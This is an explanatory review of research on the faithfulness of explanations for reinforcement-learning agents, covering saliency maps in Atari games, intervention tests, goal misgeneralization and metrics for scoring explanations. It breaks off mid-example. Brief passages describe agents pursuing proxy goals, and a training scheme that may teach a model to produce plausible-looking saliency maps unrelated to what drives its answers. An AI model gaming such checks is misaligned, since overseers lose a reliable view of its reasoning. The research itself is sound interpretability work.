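# Can explanations of reinforcement-learning agents be trusted?

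## What it means to explain a trained agent faithfully

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a warehouse or a conversation, receives a number called a reward for what it does, and gradually changes to collect more reward. Most current agents run on neural networks, whose weights are learned rather than written by hand, and people can't simply read an agent's reasons from those weights. Explainable reinforcement learning is research into why such agents act as they do. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers. An explanation of an agent is a claim about that agent, and it can be false even if it sounds good.

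### Learning from reward

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to learn to hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat observes the room temperature (the state) and switches the heater on or off (the action). It earns a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, it learns to switch the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. This rule for choosing an action based on what the agent observes is its policy. The sequence of observations, actions and rewards recorded in one run is called an episode or trajectory.

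An agent that cared only about the next reward would be a poor planner, so researchers train it on the sum of the rewards still to come, the return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker route is worth slightly more.

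An agent's value function estimates the return from a given state if the agent keeps following its current policy. A Q-value estimates the return from taking a particular action in that state and then following the policy. In a cold room, a competent thermostat's Q-value for "on" is higher than its Q-value for "off". Some agents have no separate policy network and take the action with the highest Q-value. Others learn a policy and a value function together, and the part of the network that computes the value is called the critic. The critic may respond to things that the policy ignores, so a heatmap of what affects the critic's estimate can mislead readers about what affects the agent's actions.

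### Turning preferences into a reward

For plenty of tasks nobody can write the reward down. There is no formula for a helpful answer. What people can do is look at two outputs and pick the better one, and Lambert traces the modern method to a 2017 experiment in which people compared clips of agents playing Atari games. From such choices researchers train a reward model, a second network that gives any output a score. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices like this:

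probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The agent then learns by reinforcement, with the score as its reward.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a score of 7 has no meaning on its own. The reward model is also ambiguous in a more serious way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a proxy that is underdetermined outside the data it covers. For example, if the answers people preferred were nearly always the longer ones, a model that scores quality and a model that scores length would fit the comparisons about equally well.

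### What there is to explain

In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) pooled three surveys of the field and sorted the papers by what they try to explain. They found 192 papers on the whole policy ("what is the agent's general way of deciding?") and 105 on a single action ("why did it do that, at step 82 of episode 137?"). Eleven papers deal with which moments in a single trajectory were critical, and 17 with how training produced the policy. Only three deal with what goal the agent is optimizing.

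Explaining individual decisions can miss a problem that appears only across many of them. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well except that it plays *The Final Countdown* for one query in ten. Each of those recommendations is fine on its own, so only the song's frequency needs explaining.

The means vary as much as the targets:

- A saliency map is a heatmap that marks the parts of an input to which the network's output is sensitive; one way to make it is to blur a patch of the screen and record how much the output changes.
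- A summary shows a viewer selected moments from the agent's episodes, for instance those where the best and worst actions have very different Q-values.
- A stand-in model is a simpler model, often a decision tree, that researchers fit to imitate the agent and then read in its place.
- A causal graph links actions to their effects and to reward, so that "why this action and not that one?" becomes a comparison of two chains.
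- Training-data attribution looks for the recorded experiences that most influenced a decision.
- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept, such as "there is a wall ahead", from the network's internal activations.
- A plain-language explanation may come from a template, from a second model, or from the agent itself when the agent is a language model.

### Convincing, predictive, faithful

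Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish how convincing an explanation is to humans (plausibility) from how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process (faithfulness), which people tend to confuse. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, instead define faithfulness as how accurately the explanation represents what the model does with a particular input. For an agent, a workable reading of both definitions is how accurately an explanation represents what the agent's behaviour depends on. Numerical measures of this exist, but they can disagree.

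Asking people to judge an explanation doesn't measure its faithfulness, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring whether the explanation helps people at their task doesn't work either, which they show with a thought experiment. A system answers questions about a text and highlights the words it supposedly relied on, but it actually highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, discount the silly ones, and do better at their task, even though every highlight is false by design.

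Research on agents is open to the same problem. Some systems learn to explain an agent's actions from explanations that people wrote, so they produce the reasons a person might have had. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn that such rationalizations can raise trust without being based on how the agent decides. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers routinely test explanations on no one, or else ask users how confident they feel. They propose measuring what users can do with an explanation, such as debugging an agent. That would be an improvement, but it would measure usefulness rather than faithfulness, and the highlighting system was also useful.

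Experiments suggest that the plausibility of explanations, their fidelity and the model's robustness do not always improve together. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports controlled experiments on image models with a planted shortcut. Some training methods improved the explanations' plausibility more consistently than their fidelity. One method could make the model more robust to the shortcut while its explanations became less faithful by the measure used.

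A third property is simulatability, which is how well someone who has the explanation can predict what the agent will do. It needs a baseline because if an agent walks to the right 95% of the time, anyone can predict its moves with 95% accuracy even without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) therefore counts only the improvement over predictions made without the explanation.

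There is some dispute about how simulatability relates to faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which a human or a language model does the predicting. This view has some merit, because an explanation that lets people predict an agent in situations it has never met probably captures something real. But the result depends heavily on which situations the testers choose, and an explanation can allow perfect prediction yet still misdescribe the mechanism, which is the computation inside the agent that produces its action.

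*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, by sliding one along the other and reading off the product. The sticks accurately predict what a person good at arithmetic will answer, but they don't explain how most people multiply. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines this distinction for neural networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's internal activations, layer by layer.

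Faithfulness is a demanding standard, and it isn't obvious how detailed an explanation must be to meet it. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that two systems can behave identically and share the same parts and connections, yet still carry out each step differently. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" because any explanation leaves something out, and they conclude that it is more sensible to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. For most purposes, two methods of multiplying are interchangeable if they agree on every possible pair of numbers. Problems arise when two methods agree only on the inputs someone happened to test.

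### Two cues that always appear together

Suppose an agent enters a room with two doors and food behind one of them. In every training episode, a lamp glows above the food door and a red mat lies in front of it. A policy that heads for the lamp and a policy that heads for the mat would both earn full reward.

| Lamp | Mat | Occurs in training? | Lamp policy goes | Mat policy goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
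| left | left | yes | left | left |
| right | right | yes | right | right |
| left | right | no | left | right |
| right | left | no | right | left |

Someone might explain an agent with the mat policy by saying "it goes to the lamp". This explanation is false, but it is plausible because lamps are a sensible thing to follow. It also predicts every action in every training episode, so a reader who has it scores 100% on simulatability. A million more episodes from the same rooms would not expose the error, because the true and false explanations make the same predictions in all of them.

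An intervention can expose an unfaithful explanation. It is a deliberate change to the input, the environment or the network to test whether behaviour changes as the explanation implies. For example, suppose the explanation is that the agent heads for the lamp. If the lamp is placed on the left and the mat on the right, and the agent goes right, that explanation has failed.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, with goals in place of cues. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" can stand in for "go to the cheese". They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal is also optimal for the true goal. A mouse that pursues the corner as well as it can loses no reward in such mazes. Adding a few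 distinguishing mazes does not necessarily help. If returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of training mazes, the same mouse loses at most 0.01 in average return, so any training process that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce it. In new mazes where the cheese is mostly elsewhere, the mouse still runs skillfully to the corner. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

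Reward alone does not determine which policy training will produce. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes the outcome mainly to inductive biases, the tendencies of the network and the training algorithm towards some solutions over others. An agent may learn a stand-in goal because it is easier to learn than the intended one.

The split-cue test can mislead because a room with the lamp on one side and the mat on the other is unlike anything in the agent's training. The agent may do something arbitrary there, such as walk into a wall, so one strange result is weak evidence of what it relied on in ordinary rooms. A careful experimenter would swap the sides, repeat the test in many rooms, and also move something irrelevant, such as a picture, to check that novelty alone doesn't change the agent's behavior.

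A policy may also use both cues. Suppose one goes to the lamp, or to the mat if the lamp is off. In the split room it behaves exactly like the lamp policy. If the experimenter only switches the lamp off, the agent still finds the food, so the lamp appears not to matter. It takes both tests to show that the policy uses the lamp and the mat. Two policies may also act identically in every arrangement of lamps and mats but use different internal computations. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to intervene in the network itself by overwriting an internal activation and watching what the agent does next.

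### Why agents are harder than image classifiers

Many of these methods came from work on image classifiers, which is reasonable up to a point. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) note in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that both kinds of system feed an input through an opaque network and get a single output. But a classifier in training receives the correct label for each picture, while an agent is never given the correct action and may be rewarded long after the move that earned the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this difference central to its comparison of the two. So the reason for an action may lie well outside the current moment. Gajcin and Dusparic describe an agent that must fetch a key and open the lock of the same colour. A good explanation of why it just stepped right may be that it picked up the blue key some time ago,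 or that the blue lock lies that way. A heatmap of the current screen can miss both reasons.

An agent's actions determine what it sees next. A classifier's test pictures stay the same whatever it answers, but one different move can change the rest of an agent's episode, so small errors in an explanation compound. If a stand-in model agrees with the agent on 99% of steps and the disagreements are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of matching the agent for 100 steps. After a disagreement, it may reach states the agent never visited. It would have no training examples for those states because, as Milani and colleagues note, a stand-in learns only from the states and actions in the agent's example runs.

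Memory is a further difficulty. Murphy describes an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it, so the same view of a door can correspond to many places that call for different actions. The agent copes by keeping an internal state that it updates with every observation, and so two identical screens can lead to different actions. If the lamp that shows which door to take is in the corridor before the room with two doors, rather than in the room itself, an agent with memory can still follow it. The experimenter can then no longer separate the lamp policy from the mat policy by moving the lamp in the picture of the room, because it isn't there, and has to change the corridor or the agent's memory instead.

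Part of this problem doesn't arise for language models trained on human preferences. Lambert explains that in the standard setup, the prompt is the state, the complete answer is one action, and the episode ends there, so no action affects a later prompt. But the reward is a single score for the whole answer, which may run to hundreds of words, so it is unclear which words earned the score.

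## Atari agents: testing explanations drawn from saliency maps

Old Atari games are a good place to test which objects an agent responds to. The games are simple, agents play several of them better than people do, and with the right software an experimenter can move one object and leave the rest of the screen unchanged. Researchers have also published many saliency maps of Atari agents, usually with an explanation of the agent's strategy. Many of those explanations were testable, but for years hardly anyone tested them.

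### Making a map by blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, asked how much an agent's policy changes when one small part of the screen becomes hard to see. Their method works like this:

1. Take the current frame, an 80 × 80 grid of grey pixels, and make a blurred copy of it.
2. Pick a point (i, j) and blend the two images, so that the frame is blurry around that point and sharp everywhere else:

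   altered frame = frame × (1 − M) + blurred copy × M

   Here M is a mask with one number per pixel, highest at (i, j) and fading to almost nothing about 15 pixels away.
3. Run the network on the original frame and on the altered one. Each time, record its raw score for every action. (The network turns these scores, called logits, into the probabilities of acting.)
4. Compute the saliency of the point:

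   S(i, j) = ½ × the sum over all actions of (score before − score after)²

5. Repeat at every fifth pixel across and down, 256 points in all, and lay the results over the frame as a colour.

The same procedure applied to the critic's value estimate gives a second map. Greydanus and colleagues show the policy's map in blue and the critic's in red.

Suppose an agent playing Pong, a simple table-tennis game, gives "up" a score of 2.0 and "down" a score of 0.5, so it has an 82% chance of moving up. Blurring the ball lowers the score for "up" to 1.0. The saliency of that spot is ½ × 1² = 0.5, and the chance of moving up falls to 62%. If blurring another patch raises both scores by 1, its saliency is ½ × (1² + 1²) = 1, twice that of the ball. Yet the chance of moving up is still 82%, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. So a patch can be bright on the saliency map without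 affecting what the agent does. Greydanus and colleagues used raw scores because they produced sharper maps. Saulières describes a later method, based on specificity and relevance, that is meant to count only changes that bear on the action being explained.

Saliency maps can also be made without blurring. Gradient saliency uses calculus to estimate how fast the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Object saliency paints over a whole object in the background colour and records the change in the agent's Q-values.

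### What the maps are good for

The best evidence for saliency maps comes from an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues knew the right answer in advance. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained networks to predict the expert's moves. A network could do this using only the hints. They also trained control agents on screens where the hint pixels were random. Both kinds of agent scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games.

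Thirty-one students then watched videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Without the saliency maps, 48% thought the hint-reading agent had the more robust strategy and 36% picked the control. With the maps, 26% picked the hint-reading agent and 58% the control. Human judgements are usually weak evidence about whether an explanation is faithful, but here the correct answer was known, and more students chose it when they saw the maps.

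Maps also helped with debugging. Some half-trained agents playing Ms. Pac-Man kept running into ghosts, and their maps showed high saliency on the corridors and very little on the ghosts. This gave the researchers a lead, which they confirmed by checking the reward and finding no penalty for being caught.

The same paper's other interpretations were not checked this way. The Pong agent often won with a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent was exploiting a predictable game by making a precise series of moves. That may be right, but their method blurs only the current frame, and the agent had a memory of earlier frames in which the ball was sharp. An agent that followed the ball closely could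 have produced much the same map.

They also reported that the Breakout agent switches into a "tunneling mode", digging a hole through the wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it and clear bricks quickly. The main evidence was that the left side of the wall was highlighted in the critic's saliency map. That fits an agent that aims at the tunnel, but also one whose critic merely predicts more points once a tunnel is there.

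### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how common such readings were. From 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map, they picked out the 11 that used maps to make claims about an agent's behaviour and listed every claim, 46 in total. All 46 treated bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to offer a reason for its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Eight of the claims were from Greydanus and colleagues, including the kill shot and the tunneling mode, and none of those eight had been tested. (The hint-pixel experiment isn't on the list.)

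Some of the claims would be hard to test, such as that an agent had seen a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, or that an agent near the finish of a race "celebrates in advance". Atrey and colleagues proposed a stricter form for such claims, in which each part can turn out to be false: a named object is salient, therefore the agent has learned a particular representation, which results in a particular behaviour.

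To test claims of this form they sorted interventions by what they change:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept being studied | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | stays | stays | adding noise too faint for people to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | stays | mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes | teleporting the player |

A blur produces a picture that the game could never draw, and the network's response to such a picture may be arbitrary. Atrey and colleagues therefore edited the game state (the stored positions of the ball, bricks and enemies) and let the game draw the screen. The original Atari code doesn't allow this easily, so they used a set of rewritten games that their group describes in *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019). An experimenter can pause one of these games, edit its state and resume play.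 This reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs but doesn't remove it, because an edit can still produce a screen that the agent would never reach in practice.

#### Moving the tunnel

The first claim tested was the well-known one that an agent playing Breakout has learned to recognize a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The evidence for this claim is that the gap in the bricks is salient. If the agent recognizes tunnels in general, a tunnel somewhere else should be salient too.

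Atrey and colleagues found that saliency on the tunnel weakened when they shifted the brick pattern left and grew when they shifted it right. They then moved the ball and paddle to the far left as well, because the paddle had been on the right and the agent might have responded only to tunnels near it. This didn't restore the original saliency pattern. Mirroring the bricks, either alone or with the ball and paddle, didn't preserve it either. The saliency depended on the tunnel's location, which the explanation "the agent aims at tunnels" omits.

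#### Changing the score

In Amidar, as in Pac-Man, the player moves along a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The on-screen score was often as salient as the player's figure, which is odd because a person would barely look at the score. Atrey and colleagues suspected that the agent was using the score to track its place in a memorized route.

They altered the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. All four made the agent collect less reward, to differing degrees, and often it died early. The saliency of the score hardly changed. For object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so even the highest accounts for less than 8% of the variation. (They call all but one of these correlations insignificant,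 but their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The link is weak rather than absent.)

Atrey and colleagues reasonably conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour. You can't tell from the brightness of the score whether the agent is playing well or badly. But the experiment does support the map on one point, since the agent played worse when the score was changed and so did depend on it. Nobody would have thought to check this without the map. The results are also compatible with the guess that the agent had memorized a route, although an agent that was merely confused by unfamiliar numbers might have done badly too.

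#### Moving the enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested the explanation that an agent playing Amidar had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Saliency maps had suggested this because enemies seemed to grow brighter as they approached the player. In 1,000 frames of recorded play, Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relation between an enemy's distance from the player and its object saliency. When they moved the enemies closer and farther away, the effect on saliency was close to zero for all five, with correlations between −0.063 and 0.039.

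In the blur-based maps from recorded play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer to the player, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions directly, that pattern mostly disappeared. So the watchers may have noticed a real pattern in those maps, but distance probably didn't cause it. Enemies follow fixed loops in this game, so their distance from the player is correlated with their position on the board and with how far the game has progressed.

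Tosch and colleagues tested more directly whether an Amidar agent avoids enemies, by changing how the enemies move. The agent had trained against enemies that followed fixed loops. When enemies moved by other rules and started close to the player, the agent escaped by using its jump button, and without the button it died quickly. From the usual starting positions, removing the button made little difference. Tosch and colleagues suggest that their agents had memorized the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

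### Should the map have stayed the same?

Atrey and colleagues assume that saliency should stay the same if the meaning of a scene does. A person who has the concept of a tunnel recognizes one wherever it appears, but it is an open question whether the agent has that concept. If an agent treats left and right tunnels differently, a faithful saliency map should change when the tunnel moves.

There is some evidence that Breakout agents treat tunnels differently depending on where they are. Tosch and colleagues gave an agent boards on which one column had only a single brick left, so that one hit would complete a tunnel. They did this for every brick and timed how long the agent took to clear it. An agent that aimed for tunnels should have been about as quick on the left as on the right. Instead, the agent kept sending the ball to the same places whatever the board looked like. It cleared one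 column near the centre very fast, the column beside it and some bricks in the upper left a bit more slowly, and the rest at roughly the same slow pace.

That was a different agent, trained with a different algorithm, so it doesn't settle what happened in the saliency experiment. Settling that would require recording where the same agent sends the ball on each altered board. If its aim changes along with the saliency, the map was right and the tunnel explanation was wrong. If the agent aims at every tunnel equally well while the saliency changes, the map is at fault. The tunnel experiment measured only saliency, so it is strong evidence against the tunnel explanation but much weaker evidence against the map.

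Pong offers a clearer example of an accurate saliency map leading to a wrong explanation. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents whose maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. When they hid the opponent's paddle, the agents could no longer catch the ball. The game's built-in opponent always follows the ball up and down, so its paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's height, and the agents had come to rely on it. The maps had correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle, but viewers assumed the agents were using it to track the opponent rather than the ball.

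Agents may have failed without the opponent's paddle simply because the screen looked unfamiliar. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe a milder test in which the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This breaks the usual link between paddle and ball, but each frame still looks like normal Pong. Agents did worse in this test too. Blüml and colleagues also made similar changes to many other games, most of which should make the game easier. People who had practised on 15 of the original games improved on 13 of the altered ones. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

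Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the environment is the only way to expose such shortcuts. This overstates the case a bit, since one could also intervene inside the network, but a saliency map of ordinary frames wouldn't have been enough. Blurring one patch at a time can also miss a cue that has a backup, as with the lamp and the mat, so the ball and the opponent's paddle could both look unimportant.

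### Larger studies and newer agents

The Breakout and Amidar experiments are old and used small networks. Greydanus and colleagues used four convolutional layers and a small memory. Atrey and colleagues used a network design from 2015, called their choice of model arbitrary, and tested agents on only two games. Their results show that a persuasive reading of a saliency map can be wrong, but not how often this happens or how well such readings would hold up for current systems.

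Some researchers still interpret saliency maps loosely. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), for example, takes saliency late in a flight to reflect the agent's "confidence in its trajectory". It is unclear how a measure of sensitivity could reveal confidence.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) take the criticism into account in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency on each object over a fixed set of frames, which makes it harder to pick a frame that suits an explanation. They track these totals through training, repeat their main analyses with other saliency methods, and then test the explanations they draw from the totals.

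One study compared ten Breakout agents from each of four training algorithms. By the end of training, about 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks for the DQN and QR-DQN agents, and about 20% for the A2C and PPO agents. If the DQN and QR-DQN agents relied more on the bricks, recolouring the bricks should lower their scores more. At some points in training, it reduced their scores to nearly zero, while the A2C and PPO agents played as well as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents, so the novelty of the colours alone doesn't explain the drop in scores.

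The researchers also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. Some saliency stayed on the useless ball, and in a separate test where agents could go for only one ball, they still sometimes chose it. Across the game's variants, agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours.

This is a much better use of saliency, though the claims it supports are modest. Saying that these agents depend on how the bricks look is a much weaker claim than saying that they dig tunnels. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the objects in advance and that totals per object can hide relations such as distance and speed. For example, if an agent used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, the totals for both could easily look sensible.

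Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, apply a similar check to a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Policies like this usually learn from demonstrations rather than from reward, but the problem of explaining them is the same. Their saliency method combines gradients with the network's attention weights, which govern how much each part of the input feeds into later computations. To test a map, they removed the most salient image patches each time the robot planned its next movements and let it act on what was left. If the map is right, removing those patches should hurt the robot's performance more than removing random ones.

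| Simulated tasks | Patches removed | Success, random patches | Success, patches chosen by early-layer attention | Success, patches chosen by GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 10% | 65.8% | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| Meta-World | 30% | 49.2% | 17.0% | 6.6% |
| LIBERO | 10% | 84.5% | 41.5% | 59.5% |
| LIBERO | 30% | 80.5% | 1.2% | 5.2% |

Both kinds of map clearly beat chance. The patches found by the new method were more damaging than those found by the simpler attention map on Meta-World, but less damaging on LIBERO. Agrawal and colleagues chose their method's settings based on its results on this same kind of test, which probably inflates its lead on Meta-World somewhat.

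The maps also highlight corners of the image that have nothing to do with the task. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to a known tendency of this type of network to store information about the whole scene in patches where little is happening. If so, the policy does need those patches, and removing them would harm its performance. But a person looking at the map would conclude that something in the corner of the room mattered to the robot. With the small Atari networks, the uncertainty was about what the agent used an object for, but here a bright patch may not even refer to the object at that spot.

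How the experimenter removes a patch may also matter. *VLA-Trace* (2026) covers target objects, grippers, robot bodies and backgrounds to see which of them robot policies need, and it tries several kinds of filling because each removes different visual cues. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026), which studies networks that predict how a game will unfold, replaced parts of a Breakout screen with zeros, averages or random values. All three gave nearly the same ranking of which parts mattered, and the region containing the score and bricks ranked highest. That is reassuring, but the result comes from one game and from a network that predicts the game instead of choosing moves.

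Saliency is also becoming part of training. *ActGaze* (2026) disturbs regions of a robot's view, measures how much its planned action changes, and uses the results to train an added component to locate the relevant regions. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) describes Saliency-R1, a system that uses reinforcement learning to train a model that answers questions about images. Part of the model's reward is the share of saliency that falls inside a box drawn around the relevant part of the picture. This may well teach the model to use the right evidence, but it could also teach it to produce maps that fall inside the box regardless of what its answer depends on. After such training, a sensible-looking map is weaker evidence that the model relies on the right part of the picture. Checking this would require changing what is in the box and seeing whether the answer changes.

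## Scoring saliency maps: why faithfulness measures disagree

Atrey and colleagues' method of moving tunnels and enemies around takes a lot of work for every claim tested. When a claim fails, it can also be unclear whether the map was wrong or a person misread it. Huber, Limmer and André (2022) raise both complaints in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They instead give each map a numerical score for how well it matches the agent, which a computer can do for thousands of screens without a human reader. But there are many ways to compute such a score, and they can rank the same two maps differently.

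### Five kinds of map, four games

Huber and colleagues trained agents on Breakout, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man. Each agent was a deep Q-network, which looks at the last four frames and takes the action with the highest Q-value. This kind of agent plays Breakout and Space Invaders very well and the other two games badly. The researchers compared five ways of making a map, all of which alter the screen and record how the Q-values change:

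- Occlusion Sensitivity slides a small patch of one colour across the screen and records the Q-value of the chosen action.
- Noise Sensitivity is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, which adds up the changes for all actions.
- RISE hides random parts of the screen many times over and rates each pixel by the Q-values the agent gave when that pixel was visible.
- LIME divides the screen into regions of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the Q-value from the regions left visible.
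- SARFA counts a change only to the extent that it affects the chosen action in particular, and discounts changes that reshuffle the other actions.

The first test was a sanity check. Huber and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps each time. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot when the learning is erased. Most of them did, but Noise Sensitivity maps changed little when the researchers scrambled the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's decision. Blacking out patches instead of blurring them didn't help. Counting only the change in the chosen action's Q-value helped a great deal, so the fault lay in adding up the changes for all actions. (LIME maps also looked suspiciously stable on one of three similarity measures, but probably only because the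 edges of its regions stay put whatever the network does.)

Passing this check shows that a map depends on the network, not that it is right. To test that, Huber and colleagues used an insertion test:

1. Cover the whole screen, either in black or with random pixel values.
2. Uncover the 84 pixels that the map ranks highest, about 1.2% of the screen, and record the agent's output.
3. Uncover the next 84, and so on until the whole screen is visible.
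4. Plot the outputs as a curve and take the area under it as the map's score.

If the map ranks the important pixels first, the output rises early and the area is large. For comparison, the researchers also scored maps made of random numbers.

### A good position or a good move

It isn't obvious which output to record in step 2. A Q-value reflects how good the agent's situation is as well as how good the action is. Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man agent can go left or right, and someone hides first the on-screen score and then a ghost:

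| Screen | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything visible | 50 | 48 | 1 |
| Score hidden | 30 | 28 | 1 |
| Ghost hidden | 49 | 51 | −1 |

Hiding the score lowers the Q-value of "left" by 20, yet the agent still goes left. Hiding the ghost lowers it by only 1, and the agent turns right. A map based on the Q-value would show the score as twenty times more important than the ghost. The last column separates out the preference for an action, using the estimate that Huber and colleagues adopt:

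advantage of an action = its Q-value − the average Q-value of all actions

They ran the insertion test on both quantities, with both kinds of covering, on 1,000 screens per game. These are some of the average scores for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better:

| Map | Q-value, black covering | Q-value, random covering | Advantage, black covering | Advantage, random covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
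| Occlusion, grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black patches | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred patches | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Random numbers | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

With black covering, Occlusion Sensitivity did best on the Q-value and SARFA did best on the advantage, which fits how the methods work. None of the SARFA maps of Ms. Pac-Man the researchers examined marked the on-screen score, while the other methods often marked it. The score is a good guide to how the game is going, but the agent doesn't need it to choose a turn.

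The effect of colour is harder to defend. For the same agent and game, occlusion maps made with black patches scored far above random maps when the test used black covering, but below them when it used random pixel values. Maps made with grey patches showed the reverse. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain this, because Huber and colleagues had searched 4,918 combinations of settings for ones that scored well on all four versions of the test. No method scored well on all four. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps scored slightly higher than all the tuned methods on the advantage with random covering, until the researchers changed the type of patch.

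### Three measures and a dodging agent

Insertion is one of eight measures that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, and they use three others to show how rankings can conflict. Write s(x) for the score a model gives to the output being explained, such as an agent's probability of taking a certain action. Some explanations give every input feature an amount of credit. Infidelity tests whether those credits predict what happens when the input changes:

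infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of credits and I is the amount subtracted from each feature. The predicted fall in the score, φ·I, is the sum of each feature's credit times the amount subtracted from it. The average is over the alterations the tester has chosen, and a lower average is better.

Other explanations just select a set of features, R, as the important ones. Two measures apply to these:

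sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

If the selected features are enough to produce the output, keeping only those features should change it little, so lower sufficiency scores are better. Removing them should change the output a lot if it depends on them, so higher comprehensiveness scores are better.

Suppose an agent in a shooting game has this score for "dodge":

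s = 0.6 × max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4 × x₃

The cue x₁ is a missile on the screen, x₂ is an alarm light that comes on with it, and x₃ is a low health bar. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and removing a cue sets it to 0. All three are present, so the score is 1.

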